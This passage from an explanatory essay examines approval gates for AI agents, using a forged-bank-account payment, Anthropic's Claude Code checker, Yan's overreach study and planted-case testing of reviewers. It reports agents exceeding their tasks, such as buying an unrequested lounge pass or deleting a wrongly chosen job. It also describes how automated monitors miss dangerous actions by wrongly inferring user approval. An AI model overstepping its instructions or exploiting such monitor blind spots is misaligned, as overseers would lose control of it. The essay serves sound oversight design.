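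The company could sensibly start by putting the riskiest proposals first in the sitting, so that the finance manager reaches the changed bank account before the routine renewals. If her catch rate fell towards the end, the company could shorten the sittings. Shorter sittings won't prevent every lapse, because people also become less vigilant when faults are rare.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate friction at important points. They also worry that reviewers will gradually lose their skills. In 1983, Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the more its operators lose the skills they need when it fails. A finance manager who has spent two years only approving proposals may have forgotten what a normal change of bank details looks like. Occasionally processing an invoice from start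 to finish without the agent might help the manager retain that knowledge. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessments could also preserve doctors' skills, even though the assessments didn't improve accuracy in the trial.

#### When to require a written reason

Reviewers can easily fill a "reason for approval" box with the agent's own words. If 77% of specialists repeated an agent's arguments when explaining decisions that they mostly regarded as their own, a busy reviewer will probably write "invoice matches order, payment due Friday" and feel that she has thought about it. An auditor who later reads the note will mistake the agent's rationale for the reviewer's judgement.

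The box should therefore require information that isn't in the rationale. For the changed account, it could require the name of the person she spoke to, the number she called, where she found that number and the account details the supplier gave her. She can't answer honestly without making the call, so skipping it would require a deliberate lie rather than just a lapse of attention.

Asking for this note on every payment would be wasteful, and people would soon fill it in by habit. Suppose the note takes five minutes, costs £3 in staff time and raises the catch rate by one percentage point. If one payment in 1,000 is a £180,000 fraud, the note saves an average of £1.80 per payment, which is less than it costs. If one in 50 is a fraud, as in the earlier example of emails announcing a new account, it saves £36. The company should ask for the note when bank details change, and let the finance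 manager approve an ordinary renewal without one.

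## Choosing between a human reviewer, an automated check and a fixed rule

A company can use a fixed rule or an automated check instead of having a person review every proposal. Ordinary software can apply a fixed rule, such as holding any payment to an account that changed in the past 30 days. In an automated check, a second AI model compares each action with the user's request and blocks the ones that don't fit. Both use different information than a person does, so they catch different faults.

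| Fault | Fixed rule | Automated check | Person at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries a forbidden type of action | Stops it, if the software recognises the type | Usually stops it | Often misses it among routine requests |
| The agent does more than the user asked | Stops it only if a rule happens to cover it | Looks for exactly this | Stops some of it |
| The agent misread the delivery note | Can't see it | Can't see it without the note | Sees it if she opens the note |
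| The user asked for the wrong thing | Can't see it | Can't see it, because the request is its standard | May know better |
| A fraudster sent the email about the new account | Holds the payment because the account is new | Can't tell a forgery from a genuine notice | Finds out if she rings the supplier |

The rule would hold the £180,000 payment, but it would also hold every payment to a genuinely changed account, because it can't tell a forged notice from a real one. It is useful for choosing which payments to check by phone. Suppose the company makes 1,000 payments, 50 of them to newly changed accounts, and one of those 50 is the fraudulent £180,000 payment. The finance manager makes 50 calls and doesn't have to study the other 950 proposals for this fault. If a call exposes four forgeries in five, as assumed earlier, the 50 calls prevent a loss of £144,000 on average.

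The rule has to check the right record, though. If an assistant has already copied the fraudster's number into the supplier's file, the payment will pass a rule that compares it with the file, but a rule that checks the file's history of changes will still hold it.

To catch the fraud, the finance manager would need to ring the supplier or already know that it had not changed banks. Whether the automated check could catch it depends on what information the company lets it access.

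### What Anthropic's check sees

The check in the coding agent Claude Code is the best-documented example. Fixed lists handle the easy cases before the check runs. According to Anthropic, the agent can read and search files freely and edit files inside the user's project, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project, go to the check.

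The check reads the user's messages and the actions the agent has tried to take. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote so that the agent can't cause a bad decision by claiming, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes whatever the agent's tools returned, such as the contents of a file or web page, because an attacker's text would arrive there.

The check did worse at catching agents that had gone beyond their instructions when Anthropic left this material in. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when Anthropic removed both this material and the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

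Anthropic's reason for removing the agent's words also applies to human reviewers, and it supports the earlier suggestion to hide the rationale from them at first.

The design has a serious limitation in the case of the false bank account. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a particular job, the check can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. It would have the same problem with an account number, because its input would be a request to pay this week's invoices, followed by a payment of £180,000 to an account the user had never mentioned.

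The automated check might block the payment anyway, because its instructions treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. But a check that strict would also block payments to genuine accounts unless the user had typed in every account number. Showing the check the email wouldn't help much, because a good forgery reads like a genuine notice and the fraudster could use it to deceive the check as well as the agent.

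It would be better to give the check facts that the fraudster can't alter. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic reports that, on a set of attacks new to the check, the revised version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. For payments, the equivalent information would be the account number in the original contract and the date of the last change to the supplier's file. The check could then report a mismatch, but somebody would still have to find out which number was right.

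A separate filter scans what the agent reads for attempts to hijack it. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with these defences on. Most of that resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average without the defences. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the attacks relied on a false claim instead of an instruction, and the forged email contains no instruction for a filter to find.

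### How the check goes wrong

The check works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. In tests of an early version, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage cut these false alarms to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 such actions taken from real sessions.

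In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The check can therefore accept the false premise that the user authorised an action because something in the conversation looks like approval. A person might make the same mistake for much the same reason.

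Anthropic describes the check as a poor substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure. When it made the check the default in August 2026, it still advised users to review such changes themselves.

### Adding a person to the check

A company might hope to catch more dangerous commands by having a person review whatever the automated check lets through. Anthropic's experiment shows how much this would add, because the check judged the same commands as the 1,053 human testers. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic gives enough figures to fill in the whole table.

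| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added about half a percentage point.

Part of the reason is simply that the testers caught so little. But they also did worse than usual on the commands where the check needed help. If their misses had been independent of the check's, the number stopped would have been

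1,053 × (1 − 0.110 × 0.864) ≈ 953

If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check let through, but they caught six. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Presumably some commands looked more innocent than others, and both the testers and the check tended to miss them.

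Two reviewers who look at the same text will tend to miss the same things, even if one of them is a machine. If a person could settle four in five of the remaining 116 cases by consulting another source, such as a backup or the owner of the data, she and the check together would have stopped about 1,030 of the 1,053. The testers in the experiment had no such source.

### When people write the rules

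Rules and checks did less well in an experiment from August 2026. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

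One group approved or refused every action. A second had Claude Sonnet 5 review actions automatically, allowing some and referring the rest to the user. The third wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time deciding |
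|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the differences were slightly larger among participants recruited at the start.

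This is weak evidence against fixed rules, because people wrote very few of them. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which leaves the decision until the action comes up. Those rules prompted users about 199 overreach actions, and people approved 133 of them (67%). The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreach actions they covered, along with 11 necessary actions. For private information, "never" would have blocked no necessary actions, since the day included none of that kind, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

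It is less clear why people in this group approved so many prompts, when those who decided every case approved about 40% of the same actions. The difference is partly because people who felt strongly had already written a "never" rule and so saw no prompt. But that can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which also counts the actions "never" rules successfully blocked. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. They felt no less in control than the other groups, so asking users whether they feel in control wouldn't have revealed the problem.

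A company can avoid some of this by writing the rule itself and making it decisive. It also needs a reliable way to recognise the actions the rule covers. In a separate test, Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 sort 120 software tools into categories from their descriptions. A "never" rule that used these labels would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. The rule about changed accounts doesn't have this problem, because software can compare two account numbers or read a date without a model.

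### Why the two studies rank people and machines differently

Anthropic's check outperformed its testers, 89% to 13.6%, whereas in Yan's study automated review did slightly worse than people deciding alone. The main reason is that Yan's model couldn't block an action, only allow it or refer it to the user. It referred all seven overreach actions, and people then approved 46% of them, so the 53.9% in the table measures how often people caught overreach. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions.

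In both studies, the machine was good at detecting actions that the user had not asked for. The results differ because of who made the final decision. A company that adds an automated check but sends every doubtful case to a busy reviewer may therefore end up with the reviewer's catch rate.

People also had an easier task in Yan's study. They read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages" instead of shell commands, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach, compared with a single dangerous command in a long coding session. The easier task probably explains much of the difference between 60% and 14%.

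An action can also be overreach without being dangerous. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm the user's flight, and 88% of those who decided every case approved it. Many of them may just have been glad of the help. The group that decided every case also refused 5.9% of the necessary actions, compared with 3.1% under automated review. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well reviewers distinguish overreach from necessary work, works out to about 1.8 for case-by-case approval and 2.0 for automated review. Deciding every case therefore made people a little stricter but no better at telling the two apart.

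Like Anthropic's experiment, Yan's did not test false facts, since every description that people read was accurate.

### Screening actions and judging arguments

A model that screens commands well may not be able to judge whether a proposal makes a good case. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to the second ability by showing each model pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and asking which was better. The right answer was the proposal that an experienced researcher had clearly preferred after discussion with a colleague.

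The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. Nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so a model that is good at agent work is not necessarily a good judge of proposals.

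Some of the errors would be worrying in a model used to approve proposals. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of a pair could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to plans that closely answered the question at the top of the page, despite instructions not to focus on this. The same bias might favor a payment proposal that neatly answers the user's request.

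However, *TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was only 53% before they discussed the plans, and the 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for clear preferences. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that people spent only about ten minutes on each plan and that the models couldn't search the web. Each model's score also has a margin of error of about ten points because there were only 92 pairs.

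Models do much better when they can find out whether they were right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of machine-learning experiments and see the results of each one before designing the next. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, reaching the same score with less than half as much computing (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). The two tests differ in many ways, so feedback may not explain the whole contrast. But the comparison suggests that a company reviewing proposals should use a model to look things up and compare records, and be slow to trust its opinion of an argument it can read but not test.

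### What the law requires

Some companies can't fully automate the decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or disregard it, and stop the system.

Awareness seems to be a weak safeguard, since trained doctors still followed flawed advice. Article 14 sets no minimum share of faulty proposals that reviewers must catch, so a review process could satisfy its wording and still let most of them through. The article also does not prevent a company from adding fixed rules and automated checks alongside the human reviewer.

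The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date when its rules for most high-risk systems would start to apply, and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Because the original dates may have changed, a company would need to check the current text of the Act to know what binds it in December 2026. An agent that pays suppliers would not normally count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants or scores people's credit generally would.

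### Matching the gate to the action

For most gates, the choice depends on whether the company can undo the action, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether the reviewer can reach independent evidence. An action is only reversible in practice if somebody would notice the mistake in time. A wrong price on a website is easy to correct unless customers have been paying it for six months.

The stakes are high enough to justify an independent check when

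P(premise is false) × P(check exposes it) × loss > cost of the check

Suppose a phone call to a supplier costs £3 in staff time, about 2% of genuine suppliers fail to confirm, and each needless refusal costs £50. Refusals then add £1 per call, for a total of £4. If one changed account in 50 is a fraud and calls expose four in five frauds, calling is worthwhile for any payment above £250, since 4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) = 250. For ordinary payments, if one in 1,000 is a fraud, the threshold rises to £5,000. These inputs are assumptions, and a company should replace them with its own. It should also cap the total an agent can spend on small payments, because a fraudster can split a large sum into many small ones.

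The table applies this reasoning to each combination. No experiment has tested these arrangements as a whole.

| Can the company undo it? | Stakes | Independent evidence within reach? | Suggested gate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Yes or no | Let the automated check decide, and keep a log | Editing a draft report |
| Yes | High | Yes | Run the automated check, then have a person verify the decisive premise before or soon after the action | Changing prices across a website |
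| Yes | High | No | Run the automated check, start on a small scale and set a date to review the results | Trying a new stock-ordering formula |
| No | Low | Yes | Have software look up the fact, and block the action if it doesn't match | A £40 refund against an order record |
| No | Low | No | Let the automated check decide, under a fixed cap on the total | A £20 goodwill payment |
| No | High | Yes | Hold it by rule until a person has made the independent check and recorded it | £180,000 to a changed account |
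| No | High | No | Refuse it by rule until evidence is available | The same payment when nobody can reach the supplier |

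## Measuring a gate's catch rate with planted cases

A company can adopt every suggestion so far and still not know how many bad proposals its reviewers approve. It can find out the way researchers do, by giving reviewers planted cases, which are proposals with a known fault. A careful reader could find the faults in the planted commands and code described earlier. Testing for a corrupted premise takes more preparation, because the proposal needs a good argument with a falsehood in one of its inputs.

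### Building a case

Suppose the company paid a supplier £60,000 in March. The goods had arrived, the money reached the right account and nobody has complained since, so the proposal was sound. A test team could turn it into a planted case like this:

1. Copy the proposal and its files into a test environment with no connection to live systems.
2. Choose one decisive premise and change the input behind it. Here, the team changes the supplier's account number.
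3. Run the agent again on the altered files, so that it writes a new rationale.
4. Ask a colleague who did not build the case to confirm that the right decision is now to refuse.
5. Ask another colleague, with only the reviewer's access, to confirm that she could discover the change.
6. Make sure that approving the proposal can't set off a payment.
7. Mix the case with sound proposals.

The team should make only one change, because each additional fault gives the reviewer another chance to refuse. In *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of scientific papers with planted errors, a language model similarly extracts a claim from a paper first, then alters the text to introduce an error.

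Running the agent again matters because a rationale edited by hand may still contain traces of the old facts, and the reviewer could catch a contradiction that a real fraud would not produce. If the agent notices the change and refuses to propose the payment, the team learns something about the agent but has no case to put before the reviewer.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but it matters because planted faults are not always real faults. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a check of 40 errors that software had planted in papers, which found that 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors. If those 40 cases were used to measure a catch rate, a perfect reviewer could appear to miss seven of them.

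For the changed account, the fifth step depends on a phone call, because the reviewer can expose the fault only by calling the number in the original contract. Someone who knows the true account has to answer. The company can arrange this with the supplier or have someone on the test team take the call. If nobody answers, the company can't tell from this case whether the reviewer would have caught the fault.

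Crime laboratories have a similar problem with fingerprints, because touching an object doesn't always leave a usable print. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that when a planted item yields no print at the Houston Forensic Science Center, the analyst still passes by using the right techniques in the right order. A company could likewise give credit to a reviewer who rang the supplier, got no answer and held the payment.

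Every planted case is discoverable, so the test doesn't account for faults that the reviewer has no means of finding. If she catches 40% of planted cases but could discover only 60% of real faults with her access, her catch rate for real faults is about 24%.

For the sixth step, a payment gate needs a stronger barrier than the swapped prompt text that Anthropic used. For example, the payment system could automatically reject every test case on a list that the reviewer can't see.

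The sound proposals should be copied and rewritten in the same way as the planted ones, or reviewers may learn to recognise a test by its dates or style. The sound proposals also provide the false alarm rate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI reviewers on one clean copy of each paper and three altered copies, and counts false alarms on the clean one. A human reviewer should see only one version of a case, because she might remember another version.

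A trial run will show whether the planted cases are too easy. If reviewers catch everything, the company can't tell whether a new display helps them. The first errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) were so basic that the AI models tested quickly reached the top of the scale. Making harder ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes.

### What counts as a catch

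| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Decision to approve, refuse or hold | Gives the overall refusal rate |
| Reason, in the reviewer's own words | Separates a catch from a lucky refusal |
| Time spent | Shows whether reviewers hurry, and what a catch costs |
| Sources opened and calls made | Shows whether someone who missed the fault looked in the right place |
| Decisions on sound proposals | Gives the false alarm rate |
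| Any suspicion that the case was a test | Shows whether reviewers could recognise planted cases |

Suppose three reviewers refuse the £60,000 payment. The first has rung the supplier and learned that the account is not theirs, which is a catch. The second refuses because the invoice lacks a cost code. This doesn't count, since she would have approved the fraud if the code had been there. The third writes "account has changed, holding until I reach the supplier". The team should decide before the test how to score that answer. It seems fair to count it as a catch, since she doubted the right premise and stopped the payment.

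Without this rule, a reviewer who refuses 5% of all proposals over paperwork would get credit for catching two or three of 50 planted cases without noticing any false premise. The company can report those refusals separately, because they still stop some bad payments.

The person scoring the reasons should not know who wrote them or which display the reviewer used. Software can help with the scoring, but it makes mistakes. *ProReviewer* (2026) used a language model to judge whether an AI-written review had identified a planted error, and about 12% of the detections the model credited were wrong. In those cases, the review had criticised something related to the altered claim without identifying the error. A reviewer at a payment gate would be doing the same if they wrote "I'm uneasy about this supplier" without saying what was wrong.

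### How many cases to plant

If reviewers catch 12 of 50 planted cases, the measured catch rate is 24%. The true rate could be a good deal higher or lower, since another 50 cases would give a different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a measured rate p from n cases, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 out of 50, the limits are about 14% and 37%.

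| Cases caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 25 | 11% to 43% |
| 12 of 50 | 14% to 37% |
| 48 of 200 | 19% to 30% |
| 120 of 500 | 20% to 28% |

Fifty cases are enough to show that a gate misses most faults, but not to show whether a new display has improved it. Suppose the company wants to know whether a provenance display raises the catch rate from 25% to 40%. It needs enough cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. For each version of the gate, with the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

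n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.60] ÷ (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 150

That makes 300 planted cases in total. With 50 cases per version, the company would have little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting the improvement. To detect a rise from 25% to 30%, it would need about 1,250 cases per version.

These formulas assume that every case is independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer judges m cases and her decisions have a correlation of ρ, the company should divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the effective number of independent cases. With ten cases per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, 50 cases give about as much information as 26 independent ones. Using many reviewers and many different faults helps. Some faults are far easier to catch than others, as the programmers' results showed, so 50 copies of one fault would reveal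 little about how often reviewers catch the others.

### Why most refusals can be wrong

A catch rate is also hard to interpret unless the company knows how rare real faults are. Suppose 50 of 10,000 proposals are faulty, and reviewers have a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5%. They would flag 20 faulty proposals and about 498 sound ones.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
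| Faulty | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 518 | 9,482 | 10,000 |

Only 20 of the 518 refusals are right, or about 4%. The reviewers are still useful, because a proposal they refuse is nearly eight times as likely to be faulty as an average one. Whether the refusals are worth their cost depends on how much money each faulty payment would lose. At £50 each, the 498 needless refusals cost about £25,000. That is worthwhile if the 20 correct refusals each prevent a £10,000 loss, which saves £200,000, but not if they each prevent a £40 loss, which saves only £800.

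The share of refusals that are right depends on the mix of cases, so the company can't take it from a test. If the same reviewers saw 100 planted cases and 100 sound ones, they would catch 40 of the planted cases and raise five false alarms, and 89% of their refusals would be right. The catch rate and false alarm rate are better figures to take from a test, but they can also change with the mix.

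### Rare faults are easier to miss

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to it in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% roughly quadrupled the share of targets people missed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that turned up more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

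The most relevant evidence for a working gate comes from a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with the planted cases, only about 1% of the mammograms in that period showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

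| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed during normal work, so those seven were clearly visible. The settings also differed in that everyone in the laboratory knew it was a study. But one would expect people to take more care when they believe the patients are real, and more cancers were missed during normal work.

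In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). Smaller studies reported larger increases in reluctance, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

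Nearly all of this research is about searching pictures, but an approval gate mostly involves reading. Results from the trick questions about Moses suggest that something similar happens with text, since people caught more errors when errors were common.

If d′ does stay the same, a company can correct for an unrealistic mix. Suppose reviewers in a test with many planted cases catch 60% of them and refuse 10% of the sound proposals, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. In daily work, where nearly all proposals are sound, they refuse only 2%. With the same d′ and that lower refusal rate, they would catch about 30% of the faults, half of what the test showed. This estimate is rough, but probably closer to the truth than 60%.

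### Planted cases can change what they measure

Planting faults makes faults less rare, so the test itself may make reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied this effect in students who searched for a letter among similar letters. The researchers added extra trials that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. In one experiment, students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets with these trials and 68.0% without them, while false alarms hardly changed.

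The benefit depended on what the extra trials contained. When students were looking for both a T and an O, and every extra trial had a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. By analogy, planting only changed bank accounts could make reviewers quicker to catch that fraud without helping them catch a falsified delivery note. The measured catch rate would then overstate the gate's performance for two reasons, because the test made reviewers more vigilant and did so for exactly the fault being tested.

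Other experiments give less support for planted cases as a remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and false alarms also rose. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

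The company can limit the distortion by planting few cases and spreading them out, but then a comparison takes a long time. At one planted case per 100 proposals, 300 cases require about 30,000 proposals. A small company could compare two displays in special sessions with many planted cases, then plant cases less often in daily work to estimate the actual catch rate. It could also randomly assign some reviewers one planted case per 50 proposals and others one per 200. If the first group catches a larger share of its planted cases, the planting itself is probably raising the catch rate.

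### What airports learned

Airports have planted artificial threats in screeners' real work for years. A threat image projection system adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns straight away that it was a test. The system is meant to keep screeners alert as well as to measure them, and this extra alertness makes the measured catch rate hard to interpret.

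The images don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from a European airport. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of projected threats. After weighting, 34% of the images looked unrealistic, either because the picture was badly placed or because no terrorist would hide a weapon there. The researchers conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would detect. If the airport's screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would have caught about 82% of the rest.

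The scores still help to compare screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. A company might likewise trust its planted cases more for comparing two displays than for estimating how many frauds get through.

Who runs the test also matters. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes covert tests in which local Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff sent people through checkpoints with prohibited items. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, officers did worse, which suggested that the earlier pass rates were too high. TSA officials suspected that the tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers the officers would not recognise.

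GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no results for projected threats in 2013, partly because the projection system was switched off on new X-ray machines. A gate's test results should therefore account for every planted case, including those that nobody reviewed.

### Consent, secrecy and feedback

Reviewers should know that planted cases exist, but not when they will appear or what they will contain. The radiologists gave written consent before the study began, and none reported recognising a planted mammogram during normal work. Before planting the first case, a company should tell reviewers what it will record, who will see individual results and whether those results can affect anyone's job.

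Telling people which cases are tests would defeat the purpose. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised test samples than on declared ones. In Houston, a quality team separate from the analysts prepares the planted cases and copies the packaging, paperwork and wording of ordinary ones. From 2015 to 2018, the laboratory completed 901 planted cases, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

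The company should ask reviewers afterwards which cases they suspected were tests, and report the catch rate with and without those cases. If reviewers suspected four of the 12 cases they caught, and none of the others, the rate falls from 24% (12 of 50) to 17% (8 of 46). They might have caught some of the four anyway, so the true rate is probably between the two.

Reviewers have to be told that a case was planted before a refusal does any damage, because a reviewer who thinks she has found a fraud may freeze the supplier's account or call the police. Evans and colleagues told radiologists that a mammogram was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, after their decision was on record. Those running a test at a payment gate can likewise tell the reviewer once she has given her reason. Anyone outside the company who might take her call also needs to know about the test.

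The company can hold feedback on misses until the measurement is over, since the programmers fixed many more silent defects after seeing their first results. It can then show each reviewer the premise she missed and the check that would have exposed it. It should avoid confirming every ordinary approval as correct. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect in experiments that gave feedback after every trial, probably because people who are repeatedly told "correct, nothing there" come to expect nothing.

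Reviewers should also see their false alarms. If a company shows them only their misses, or punishes only misses, they can improve their scores by rejecting more proposals, including sound ones.
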